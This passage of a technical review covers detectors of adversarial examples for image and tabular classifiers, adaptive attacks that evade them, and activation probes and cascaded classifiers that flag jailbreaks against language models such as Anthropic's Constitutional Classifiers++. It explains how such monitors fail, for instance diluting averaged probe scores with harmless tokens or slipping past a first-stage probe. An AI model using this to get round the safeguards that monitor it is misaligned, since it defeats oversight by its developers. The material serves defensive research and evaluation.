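| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 19.91% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 22.64% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The prediction and confidence rules fail on different attacks, much as in the invented example. When C&W stops just past the network's boundary, the surrogate often keeps the original class with enough confidence to pass the confidence rule. PGD moves the input much further, so the surrogate also switches to the network's new class, but with lower confidence.

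Results on other datasets support the suspicion that sharing activations hurts the prediction rule. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), the surrogates for this rule took raw pixels as input and detected 89% to 90% of PGD examples with $\epsilon = 0.2$, compared with 20% on CIFAR-10. The images and networks also differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Combining the two rules kept the strengths of both. The prediction part required both logistic regression and the SVM to disagree with the network. The confidence part required only one unsure surrogate, but Feldsar and colleagues lowered the thresholds to avoid extra false alarms. Their summary scores imply that the combination caught about 93% of attacks overall. It was weakest against a version of JSMA that makes the same change to every image, catching 47.56% of those attacks.

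The perfect scores on PGD come from very large changes. A budget of 0.1 allows each colour value to change by 25 levels out of 255, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8. Lorenz and colleagues' Fourier detector also did very well against large budgets and got worse as the budget shrank. Feldsar and colleagues didn't test PGD at 8 levels, but their C&W results suggest that smaller changes are harder for surrogates to catch.

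They also compared the surrogates with four earlier detectors. Feature Squeezing, which simplifies the image and checks whether the network's answer changes, caught 96.05% of C&W examples on CIFAR-10 but none of the PGD ones, though Feldsar and colleagues couldn't reproduce the better results its designers reported. MagNet, which checks whether the answer changes after a network trained on clean images reconstructs the input, caught 82.37% of C&W and nearly all PGD examples, but at most 54% of FGSM ones. The combination of surrogates was more consistent on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, MagNet was clearly better. It caught every attack at a false positive rate of 5.32%, while the surrogates caught 93.21% at 5.76%.

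### Tuning on a single attack

The surrogates never train on attacked images, but the tuning set determines which of them vote. In the results above, this set included every attack used in the test, which favours the detector, so Feldsar and colleagues repeated the selection with one attack at a time.

On CIFAR-10, detection depended heavily on the attack used for tuning. When the tuning set contained only C&W, JSMA, DeepFool or FGSM, all three rules detected BIM and PGD poorly. Tuning on C&W alone gave the worst ensembles on every dataset, while tuning on BIM or PGD alone gave ensembles close to the best. The earlier detectors were often just as sensitive to the tuning attack. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, MagNet caught all BIM examples when tuned on BIM and none when tuned on DeepFool.

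A designer can avoid the problem by using the SVM alone, which requires no tuning set and so no guess about the attack. Feldsar and colleagues score the options by a weighted average of the detection rate and the share of clean images accepted, with more weight on the latter. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the SVM alone scored about as well as the ensembles tuned on every attack. The largest loss was still modest. It occurred on CIFAR-10, where the confidence rule's score fell from 89.24 to 83.66.

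### An attacker with a copy of the surrogates

Feldsar and colleagues also tested a limited-knowledge attacker, in the sense used earlier. This attacker knows every parameter of the network, the types of surrogate and the settings used to train them, but doesn't have the trained surrogates or their training data. The attacker therefore trains copies of the surrogates on similar datasets, using EMNIST in place of MNIST and STL-10 in place of CIFAR-10.

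Decision trees and nearest-neighbour votes have no useful gradient, so the attack uses particle swarm optimisation. It moves a group of candidate images around and steers them towards the best ones found so far, using only the models' outputs. Against the distance rule with $n$ surrogates, the search maximises

$$|p(x) - p(x')| + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_s \left[d_s(x) - d_s(x')\right],$$

where $p$ is the network's probability for the true class and $d_s$ is the distance between the network and surrogate $s$. The first term rewards a wrong answer from the network, and the second rewards agreement between the network and the surrogates. The search stops when an image fools the network and passes the attacker's copy of the detector. Feldsar and colleagues then tried the results, about 100 images per dataset, on the real detector.

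| Attacks caught | Prediction | Distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unaware attackers | 91.35% | 91.99% | 89.12% |
| MNIST, informed attacker | 74.26% | 16.83% | 89.11% |
| CIFAR-10, unaware attackers | 75.52% | 87.93% | 82.32% |
| CIFAR-10, informed attacker | 69.30% | 51.48% | 72.27% |

They conclude that the detection rates don't drop significantly, which is hard to accept for the distance rule. They attribute its failure to high thresholds, which averaged 0.85 on MNIST. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the surrogate gives 0.3 and 0.7, the distance is only 0.8, so the image passes even though the two models predict different classes. The prediction rule caught about 80% of the images made to evade the distance rule on MNIST and 78% on CIFAR-10.

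The confidence rule performed best, but part of its success may come from a weak search. On MNIST the search needed 10,000 queries on average, compared with 51 for the undefended network. The surrogates' confidence thresholds averaged 99.97%, but the less confident surrogate averaged only 41% on the finished images. Feldsar and colleagues don't report how often the search beat even the attacker's own copy. If it rarely did, the high detection rate is little evidence of how the rule would perform against attackers with a better search.

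There are two reasons to expect the search to work poorly. The MNIST detector included a decision tree, whose confidence changes only when an image crosses from one branch to another, so most small steps leave it unchanged. The objective also sums the surrogates' confidences, although one unsure surrogate is enough to raise an alarm. The search can therefore improve its objective by raising a confidence that is already high enough, which resembles the wasted perturbation that Bryniarski and colleagues describe.

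On CIFAR-10, more than a quarter of the informed attacks passed the confidence rule, with a mean L2 distortion of 1.53 compared with 1.41. Both surrogates in that ensemble, logistic regression and an SVM, have gradients that a perfect-knowledge attacker could combine with the network's, as Carlini and Wagner did for other detectors. Such an attack would probably do better than a swarm attack working from a copy, but nobody appears to have published that test.

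### Deep neural rejection

RBF scores fall as inputs get farther from the training data, so they offer a more direct way to reject unfamiliar inputs. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis et al., 2020) describes several detectors that use this property or a similar one. Neural rejection puts an RBF SVM on the network's last hidden layer and rejects an image if no class gets a high enough score. Deep $k$-nearest neighbours looks up the most similar training images at each layer and rejects an image if their labels don't support the prediction.

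Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, extended neural rejection to several layers, on the theory that an attacked image may look normal at the last layer and strange earlier on. The detector works as follows for ten classes:

1. Train an RBF SVM on each of three layers to predict the image's class. Each SVM gives ten scores.
2. Feed the resulting 30 scores to another RBF SVM, which combines them into ten final scores.
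3. Answer with the highest-scoring class, or reject the image if that score is no higher than a threshold $\theta$.

The combining SVM trains on scores for images that the other SVMs weren't trained on, because their scores on their own training images are unrealistically good. Training and setting the rejection threshold require only clean images. Sotgiu and colleagues set the threshold to reject 10% of clean images, whereas Carlini and Wagner ask for results at a 1% false positive rate.

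Unlike Feldsar's surrogates, which check the network's answer, these SVMs replace it. As Crecchi and colleagues point out, the final decision does not use the network's own prediction. An attacker therefore has to fool only the SVMs, and the same scores determine both the class and whether the input is rejected.

Sotgiu and colleagues designed an attack with this in mind. For an image of true class $y$, it minimises

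$$\Omega(x') = s_y(x') - \max_{j \ne y,\, j \ne \text{reject}} s_j(x')$$

within an L2 budget. This lowers the score of the true class and raises that of its strongest rival. Because the rejection class is left out of the maximum, the search gains nothing by moving towards it. If the true class scores 0.2, the best wrong class 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, for instance, the detector rejects the image. The attack keeps pushing the wrong class upwards, and succeeds once that score passes 0.5 and is the highest.

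The results are plotted as curves for MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the changes were small, the detector rejected more images as the attack budget grew, because the attacked images lay far from the training data. When the changes were larger, it could no longer tell attacked images from clean images of the wrong class. Deep neural rejection did slightly better than single-layer neural rejection, and both did better than the undefended network. Some of the gain came from classifying more of the accepted images correctly. At moderate budgets on CIFAR-10, the single-layer version rejected more images but was less accurate overall.

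Pintor and colleagues later found that the attack used in this evaluation was faulty. The evaluation had looked careful because the attacker knew everything and the defence failed at large budgets, as any defence should. Pintor and colleagues reran the attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8 levels out of 255 and measured robust accuracy, the share of images on which the attack fails.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
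|---|---|
| Original | 75% |
| Repaired | 3% |
| AutoPGD, cross-entropy loss | 2% |
| AutoPGD, DLR loss | 20% |

The original attack's steps were proportional to the size of the gradient, so they were tiny where the RBF scores were flat. With a gradient of 0.00001 and a step size of 0.3, a pixel moves by 0.000003, and 50 such steps cover about 0.5% of the perturbation budget. Some images also got stuck in the rejection region. The repaired attack took more steps, made their size independent of the gradient's size, and used a loss that steers away from rejection.

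AutoPGD, a standard attack that adjusts its own step size, did just as well with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The alternative DLR loss divides by a difference between class scores. That difference is close to zero where the RBF scores are all nearly equal, and the loss stops being useful there. A tester who ran only the DLR version would have reported 20% robust accuracy for a detector that had 2% or less.

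The original test already included an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, so such knowledge doesn't guarantee a strong attack. The attack was weak because of the same flatness that SafetyNet uses on purpose, although Sotgiu and colleagues chose the RBF kernel to reject unfamiliar inputs. Pintor and colleagues say that nobody had previously found this defence vulnerable.

Running such a detector can also be slow, because every chosen layer adds its own support vectors. Crecchi and colleagues replace each SVM with a small RBF network:

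$$f(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|z - z_i\|^2}{\gamma_i}\right) + b$$

The designer chooses the number of reference points, $m$, instead of leaving it to SVM training. Training also moves each point $z_i$ to where it is most useful and gives it its own width $\gamma_i$. They report needing up to 73 times fewer reference points on MNIST and up to 50 times fewer on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy on clean or attacked images. They tested this design with their own adaptive attack, but Pintor and colleagues didn't include the design in their retest.

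### Surrogates for tabular data

Models for credit scoring or fraud detection work on tables, where each row is a case and each column an attribute. *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data* (Wawrowski, Biczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate to find past cases similar to a new one. The surrogate consists of 2,500 "approximation reducts", small sets of columns that are nearly enough to determine the model's decision. A past case is a neighbour of the new one if the two match on all the columns in at least one of these sets.

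Suppose a loan model refuses an applicant. Income and credit score form one set of features, and 20 past applicants match this applicant on both. Of these neighbours, 18 were good candidates for approval and only 2 have the label that the model predicted, so the "prediction consistency" is 0.10. If the surrogate gives approval a probability of 0.97, its uncertainty, measured as entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.19. Wawrowski and colleagues derive a rule from their experiments that signals an attack when uncertainty is below 0.23 and prediction consistency is below 0.35, so it would flag this applicant.

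Their main detector instead averages and summarises eight such measures over a whole dataset, adds a few facts about the dataset, and passes the resulting 59 numbers to a random forest or to XGBoost, another method that combines many decision trees. This classifier does train on attacked data. *Detecting and Isolating Adversarial Attacks Using Characteristics of the Surrogate Model Framework* (Biczyk and Wawrowski, 2023), an earlier paper, shows the format, with one row for each combination of dataset, model and attack. The detector therefore decides whether an entire batch of records has been attacked, which is much easier than judging a single record.

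The 2025 experiments cover 22 datasets, four kinds of model and seven attacks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of clean batches accepted, was between 0.94 and 0.97. That result needs some discounting:

- One of the 59 numbers is the model's own balanced accuracy on the batch, which typically fell by about 0.7 under attack. Without it, the random forest's score on unfamiliar datasets fell from 0.95 to 0.86. Together with its detection rate of 0.97, this implies that it flagged about a quarter of clean batches.
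- Several of the other measures also use the true label of each new record. A bank doesn't know whether an applicant will repay when it decides on the loan, so the detector could work only afterwards.
- The test on unfamiliar attacks reports a precision of exactly 1 in every run. Biczyk and Wawrowski describe its test set as the data for one attack, so it seems to have contained no clean batches and can't reveal false alarms.

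Wawrowski and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector, and they warn that such an attacker might choose changes that keep a record consistent with its neighbours. Attacking fewer records might also be enough to evade the detector, since altering 10 records in a batch of 1,000 can move the average of any measure between 0 and 1 by at most 0.01.

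## Verifiers trained against adaptive attacks, and detectors moved to new networks

Feldsar and colleagues kept attacked images out of their surrogates' training. The opposite approach is to attack the detector throughout its training and teach it to detect the attacked images. Metzen and colleagues proposed this in 2017, in the same paper where they defeated their own detector. Reported detection rates are much higher for later versions, but mostly against attacks similar to the one used in training. The most recent version, from 2026, trains a second network to check the first one's answers, and still misses more than half of the attacks designed to evade it.

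### Retraining a detector on the attacks that beat it

Metzen's joint attack gives a weight of $\sigma$ to fooling the detector and $1-\sigma$ to fooling the classifier. Hardening the detector means minimising its loss on the images this attack produces:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma}\left[\tfrac12 J_{\text{det}}(x, 0) + \tfrac12 J_{\text{det}}(x'_\sigma, 1)\right], \qquad x'_\sigma \approx \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; (1-\sigma)J_{\text{cls}}(x') + \sigma J_{\text{det}}(x', 1)$$

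Here $\phi$ denotes the detector's parameters, and the labels 0 and 1 stand for clean and adversarial. The attacker tries to raise $J_{\text{det}}(x', 1)$, and training adjusts $\phi$ to lower it. The classifier stays frozen throughout the following loop.

1. Take a small batch of clean training images and pick each one for attack with probability 0.5.
2. Draw $\sigma$ at random between 0 and 1, so that the detector meets attackers with different priorities.
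3. Run the joint attack on the chosen images, using the detector's current gradient.
4. Update the detector on the mixed batch, and start again with the next one.

The attack changes the same image differently each time it comes up, because the detector has changed since the last time. Metzen and colleagues were concerned that the detector and attack would keep adapting to each other without settling, but the training converged without careful tuning. On CIFAR-10, with changes of one level out of 255, the original detector was close to chance at the worst values of $\sigma$, while the hardened one was more than 70% accurate at every value.

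That is a real improvement, but 70% is far too low for a filter, and the test used the same attack as the training. Metzen and colleagues suggest that images that fool the hardened detector may have become harder for gradient descent to find. If so, such images still exist, and a better search might find them.

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, train one detector for each class. The detector for class $k$ minimises

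$$\mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(h_k(x+\delta), 0)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\left[L(h_k(x), 1)\right].$$

The "cat" detector must accept real cats and reject pictures of anything else, including those an attacker has altered to pass as cats. When the classifier labels an input "cat", the system runs only that detector. The attack used in training has to fool only the detector, so it is less constrained than a real attack, which must also fool the classifier. Yin and colleagues report that evading the system required a mean L2 distortion of 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The previous best figures were 3.68 and 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner needed to evade detection based on dropout uncertainty.

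They also found that an attack on the combined function $G$ tended to stall, with the classifier's answer flipping back and forth while the detector kept flagging the image. Pursuing one goal at a time worked better. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) calls their adaptive attack well motivated, and adds that its own researchers "initially believed" the defence would resist the attacks they tried, which implies that it didn't.

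### RADAR's near-perfect scores

RADAR, the method in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, is a 2024 version with a stronger training attack. Its detectors are full-sized image networks that take the pixels as input. They train first on PGD examples, then for 20 more passes through the data on examples from Bryniarski and colleagues' orthogonal attack. Before this second stage, all 18 detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD, but 15 had 0.00 against the orthogonal attack. Afterwards, every AUC against the orthogonal attack was at least 0.95. At a 5% false positive rate and with perturbations of up to 16 levels out of 255, that attack succeeded at most 5% of the time.

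These would be the best results of any detector described so far, but they are doubtful because the attack did worse as its budget grew. At smaller budgets it succeeded up to 17% of the time against some detectors. A budget is only an upper limit, so a competent search would do at least as well with a larger one. An attacker could therefore succeed more often than the figures at 16 levels suggest. The attack's step size of 0.03 is also nearly half of the 16-level budget, which makes the search coarse.

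After the second training stage, the attacker's loss soon levelled off at values orders of magnitude higher than before. The paper presents this as a sign of robustness, but the loss would also level off if the attacker's search had got stuck.

*New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Twenty steps of an alternating attack cut the detection rate to 50.67%, and five passes of retraining brought it back to 95.74%.

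### How "Learning to Verify" works

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, keep the classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, which does the classifier's own task. In this it resembles a surrogate. If the classifier answers $\hat y$ and the verifier gives that class a probability of $\pi(\hat y \mid x)$, the anomaly score is

$$A(x) = 1 - \pi(\hat y \mid x).$$

If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.15, the score is 0.85. The system rejects the image if the threshold for "dog" is 0.85 or lower. Each class has its own threshold, and about 5% of the clean images the classifier assigns to that class score above it.

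Both networks are ResNet-18s, and the verifier starts as an exact copy of the classifier. Training must make the verifier differ from the classifier on attacked images and agree with it on clean ones.

The training uses activation signatures, which are short descriptions of what the classifier's inner layers normally do for each class. To build one for "dog", Vashagh and Razavi-Far collect activations from eight late layers for genuine dogs and for attacked images that the classifier calls "dog". They pick up to 256 activations whose values best distinguish the two groups. For each chosen activation $j$ they record the median over clean dogs, $\mu_{cj}$, and a typical spread, $\rho_{cj}$. An image's distance from the signature of class $c$ is then

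$$d_c(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} h\left(\frac{a_j(x) - \mu_{cj}}{\rho_{cj}}\right), \qquad h(q) = \begin{cases} q^2/2 & |q| < 1 \\ |q| - 1/2 & |q| \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

where $K$ is the number of chosen activations. If a signature had two activations, one 0.6 spreads from its median and the other 4 spreads away, the distance would be $(0.18 + 3.5)/2 = 1.84$. The function $h$ grows in a straight line for large deviations, so one wild activation can't swamp the rest.

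A second quantity, the margin $m_c$, is the distance to the signature of class $c$ minus the distance to the nearest competing signature, computed with a smooth version of the minimum. Vashagh and Razavi-Far combine distance and margin into a penalty $Q(x, c)$, which is zero when both have their typical values for clean images of class $c$. If $c$ is "dog", a low penalty means that the classifier's internal representation of the image resembles that of a clean dog image.

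The signatures serve only to make the training attacks harder. For an image $x$ of true class $y$ and a chosen wrong class $r$, the attack looks for

$$\tilde x \approx \arg\min_{\|u - x\|_\infty \le 8/255}\; \ell(f(u), r) - \ell(g(u), y) + 0.05\, Q(u, r).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is the verifier, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when a network gives the stated label a high probability. The first term makes the classifier answer $r$, the second makes the verifier lose the true class, and the third makes the activations resemble those of a real member of $r$. The search takes seven PGD steps. The verifier then trains to minimise

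$$\ell_s(g(x), y) + 1.5\,\ell_s(g(\tilde x), y) + 0.5\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,g(x)\big).$$

The first two terms train the verifier to predict the true class of the clean and the attacked image, using slightly softened labels to discourage extreme probabilities. The last term, called distillation, penalises the verifier when its probabilities on clean images differ from the classifier's.

The training attack differs slightly from the one a real attacker would run. It pushes the verifier away from $y$, but not towards $r$. An image that the classifier labels "dog" and the verifier labels "horse" satisfies the training attack, yet the system would reject it.

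### What the verifier catches

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the system on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, with three training runs for each. For each run, they generated 1,000 attacked images that made the classifier give a chosen wrong answer, using attacks that also targeted the verifier. The bypass rate is the share of those images that the system accepted.

| Dataset | Clean images rejected | PGD caught at 1% false positives | PGD bypass rate | C&W-style L2 bypass rate |
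|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 21.5% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 5.1% | 24.8% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 5.3% | 29.0% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

More than half of the PGD examples went undetected on every dataset. Four simpler detectors, including a Mahalanobis score and a logistic regression on activations, did far worse. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each one directly, at least 96.9% of attacks bypassed it. However, none of the four was trained on adaptive attacks, and the comparison leaves out detectors that were, such as RADAR.

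In ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, adaptive training accounted for nearly all of the verifier's performance. Without it, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.66% to 0.98%, and the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. This is expected, because a verifier trained without attacks stays close to the copy it started from, so its score is little more than the classifier's own uncertainty.

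The signatures made detection worse. Removing them raised the AUC under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 79.1% to 83.2% and lowered the bypass rate from 57.2% to 51.1%. The pattern was the same on SVHN. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images, mainly on CIFAR-10. The extra term may weaken the training attacks by interfering with their search, which has only seven steps. Adversarial training with weaker attacks usually reduces clean accuracy less but also adds less robustness. A designer who cares mainly about catching attacks would do better to leave the signatures out.

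The poor L2 results may reflect the attack's larger budget as well as the change in how distortion is measured. A change of 8 levels in every value of a 32 by 32 colour image has an L2 size of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, and the L2 attack could go up to 3.0. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN it could therefore make much larger changes than any in the training. STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels. If the verifier used them at full size, as its longer running time suggests, the same calculation gives 5.2, so the L2 attack had a smaller budget than the training attack. That would explain why the verifier did well on STL-10 and almost nowhere else.

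### Whether the attacks were strong enough

The evaluation is more careful than most. The attacks targeted the verifier's own score and fooled the classifier at least 96.4% of the time. Two L-infinity attacks that were absent from training gave nearly the same results as PGD, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the attacks are so similar. One is AutoPGD, and the other runs 80 steps of PGD on images from AutoAttack, so a weakness in the search could affect all three.

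The attacker also had to reach one wrong class fixed in advance. Most attackers would settle for any wrong answer, and with ten classes they could try all nine wrong ones. If two attempts were independent and each had a 57% chance, at least one would succeed 82% of the time. Attempts on the same image aren't independent, but a choice of target classes can only help the attacker, so the measured bypass rates are best read as minimums.

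*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes two tests of the attack itself. In the first, the tester modifies the defence so that an undetected adversarial example certainly exists within the budget, then checks whether the attack finds it. In the second, the attack must find an adversarial example that the detector does flag. An attack that ignores the detector can't steer towards either result, so it can't reliably pass both tests. Neither RADAR's designers nor Vashagh and Razavi-Far report such tests. No outside group appears to have tested "Learning to Verify" yet, probably because the method is so new.

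### GraphRectify: moving a detector to a new network

A detector that uses activations becomes useless if the owner replaces the network, because the new network's activations differ in number and meaning. Detectors that use pixels don't have this problem. RADAR's detectors, for example, mostly kept an AUC of 0.99 or higher when protecting classifiers they hadn't been trained with.

*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) splits an activation-based detector into a part specific to one network and a part that can be moved to other networks. The detector takes activations from four depths of the network, averages each over the image, and uses a small layer to turn each average into 128 numbers, called a node. It then links the four nodes by cosine similarity, counting negative similarities as zero and each node's link to itself as 2. For example, if node 1 has similarities of 0.5, 0.2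 and $-0.3$ with the others, its links total 2.7. Dividing by that total gives a weight of 0.74 for node 1 itself and 0.19, 0.07 and 0 for the others. The detector mixes the nodes by these weights twice, then a small network computes the score.

The linking, mixing and scoring parts move to the new network unchanged. Only the layers that build the nodes are new, together with four small correction networks $R_i$:

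$$\tilde v_i = v_i^{\text{new}} + 0.1\tanh\left(R_i(v_i^{\text{new}}, v_i^{\text{old}})\right)$$

The old network computes $v_i^{\text{old}}$ from the same image. The correction can shift each of the 128 numbers by at most 0.1. The new layers train on clean images and PGD examples made for the new classifier.

The table compares a detector moved to a new network with one trained from scratch on that network. The figures are AUCs averaged over three changes of network and four attacks.

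| Share of training images | CIFAR-10, scratch | CIFAR-10, moved | STL-10, scratch | STL-10, moved | SVHN, scratch | SVHN, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.867 | 0.826 | 0.727 | 0.564 | 0.771 | 0.903 |
| 5% | 0.910 | 0.933 | 0.802 | 0.758 | 0.838 | 0.944 |
| 25% | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.824 | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.943 |
| 100% | 0.888 | 0.932 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.821 | 0.954 |

Moving the old detector without adaptation gave an average AUC of 0.299, worse than guessing. With adaptation, the moved detector overtook one trained from scratch at 5% of the data on CIFAR-10 and at 25% on STL-10. Both shares are a little over 2,000 images, because STL-10 has far fewer labelled images than CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the moved detector was ahead from the start. Its gain was largest for the move from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, a network of a different family, where its AUC was 0.850, compared with 0.781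 for the detector trained from scratch.

Some of the moved detector's advantage may come from extra training. Each pass used at most 2,560 images. On CIFAR-10, the moved detector and the one trained from scratch each got only five passes on the new network, but the moved detector's graph had already had ten on the old one. Extra training can't explain all of the advantage, because the gap was wider on SVHN, where both detectors had 30 passes on the new network.

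The scores are surprising because the detectors were tested against adaptive attacks but not trained on them. In "Learning to Verify", detectors without adaptive training had AUCs close to zero under direct attack at the same budget of 8 levels, but here even the detectors trained from scratch averaged 0.840. The most likely reason is that the attack was weak. GraphRectify's AUC was 0.836 against one-step FGSM and 0.912 against the 100-step attack, although more steps should make an attack harder to detect.

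One cause may be that the attack weighted the classifier's loss and the detector's loss equally throughout, which can waste perturbation. Bryniarski and colleagues designed their attacks to avoid this waste.

A second possible problem is that GraphRectify's published procedure excludes the old network's nodes from the gradient calculation, even at inference. If the attack ran through the same code, it could not use gradients to determine how changing the image would change those nodes. Removing the nodes lowered the AUC by 0.058, and part of that difference could come from the missing gradients.

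### What each option costs

Training a detector against adaptive attacks takes a lot of compute because every attack step needs gradients from two networks. With seven attack steps and two networks of equal size, "Learning to Verify" needs about 16 forward and backward passes per batch, compared with about 8 for ordinary adversarial training. RADAR used 100 steps, and its designers say it takes substantially more compute than conventional adversarial training. They cut ImageNet down to 50 classes to make training feasible.

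GraphRectify takes much less computation to train, since it updates only a few small layers and attacks only the classifier. But the owner has to run the old network alongside the new one for as long as the detector is in use. The verifier and RADAR also roughly double the computation per image.

A robust classifier needs no extra computation per image, but it loses some accuracy on clean images. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) found that a detector cut the share of successful attacks further than adversarial training did, to between 5% and 8%, and was less likely to hurt performance on clean data. The attacks came from other training runs, though, so they weren't made to evade that detector.

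"Learning to Verify" allows a closer comparison, because its verifier is an adversarially trained classifier. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the verifier alone is 85.7% accurate and the fixed classifier 93.4%. The combined system rejects 5.6% of clean images. Even if the classifier was right about all of those, the system would answer about 87.9% of clean images correctly. Adding the fixed classifier to the verifier therefore raises clean accuracy by between 2 and 8 percentage points and doubles the computation. Whether it also improves safety depends on how often the verifier alone gives a wrong answer under attack, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report.

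An owner can also combine adversarial training with a detector. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) adversarially trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and added a detector without changing it. The detector had a better trade-off between caught attacks and false alarms than it had on the ordinary network. It relies on how far clean images lie from the class boundary, and robust training increases that distance. The benefit may therefore not carry over to detectors that use other signals.

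## Activation probes that flag attacks on language models

A language model computes activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes. An activation probe is a small classifier, often linear, that uses those activations to flag harmful requests. Many of these requests are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get answers the model was trained to refuse. Anthropic and Google have deployed probes on their commercial models, and both describe systems in which a probe selects inputs for a larger classifier to check. Probes do well in tests and take very little compute to run, but a threshold that gives few false alarms on one kind of text may give many on another.

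### What changes when the input is text

An image detector looks for traces of a change that people can barely see. Someone attacking a language model doesn't have to keep changes small and can rewrite the whole prompt. But the attacker usually wants harmful information, so the request or the answer has to contain it in some form. A probe can therefore look for the harmful content itself, even if it wasn't trained on that particular attack.

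Other things are harder with text than with images. Harmless requests can closely resemble harmful ones, as when a student asks how a famous break-in worked. Testers have to judge how harmful an answer is, because they can't just compare a label with the correct one. They also have no measure of distortion, so they often report how much effort it took to break the system. Prompts range from a few tokens to about a million, whereas an image network usually takes images of one size.

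### From token scores to an alarm

A linear probe gives token $t$, with activations $h_t$, the score

$$s_t = w \cdot h_t + b.$$

The probe is a logistic regression that turns this score into a probability, as the earlier one did with its combined density and distance scores.

The probe then has to pool the token scores into one number. It can average them, or take the highest value of a moving average $m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)m_{t-1}$ that starts from zero. Suppose each token has two activations, with $w = (2,-1)$, $b = -1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

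| Token | Activations | Score | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 1 | −1 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | −2 | −1.25 |
| 3 | 2.5, 0 | 4 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 2, 0 | 3 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.5, 1 | −1 | 0.59 |

The mean score is 0.6, a probability of 65%, and the highest moving average is 2.19, or 90%. With a threshold of 50%, both methods flag the text. Adding 95 harmless tokens that each score −1 lowers the mean to −0.92, or 28%, so the mean no longer flags the text. The highest moving average is still 2.19, so that method still does.

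Taking the highest value can cause false alarms on long harmless texts, because they offer many chances for a brief run of high scores. If each stretch of 100 tokens independently had a 0.01% chance of causing a false alarm, a million-token prompt would have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops a language model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its training data come from a method introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which generates synthetic examples from written rules about what the model may and may not help with, and adds large pools of harmless text. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 scored each prompt together with its answer, and about a quarter of the data was enough to train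 a probe to reproduce those scores.

The probe's features are the activations of every layer, joined into one vector. On a set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (attempts by people hired or invited to break the system), the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to decide while the model is still writing. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences and only one of them turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$, and weight the loss at each position by

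$$\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

If an exchange had only two positions, with averages of −3 and 2, their weights would be 0.7% and 99.3%. A harmless opening with the lower average would then contribute almost nothing to the loss, even if the exchange as a whole were harmful. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on the highest score, which is the one that could cause a false alarm.

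The probe stopped nearly as many attacks as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a language model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

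In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku-based classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted sum of their scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Combining them helps because their errors overlap less than those of two language-model classifiers. The probe's threshold can be low, since a false alarm at this stage only uses some extra computation. But an attack that the probe misses never reaches the classifier, much as a single "clean" verdict ended the check in Li and Li's cascade of SVMs.

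Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Some of those refusals may have been justified. The table compares this system with three others that Anthropic tested.

| System | Relative compute cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
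|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
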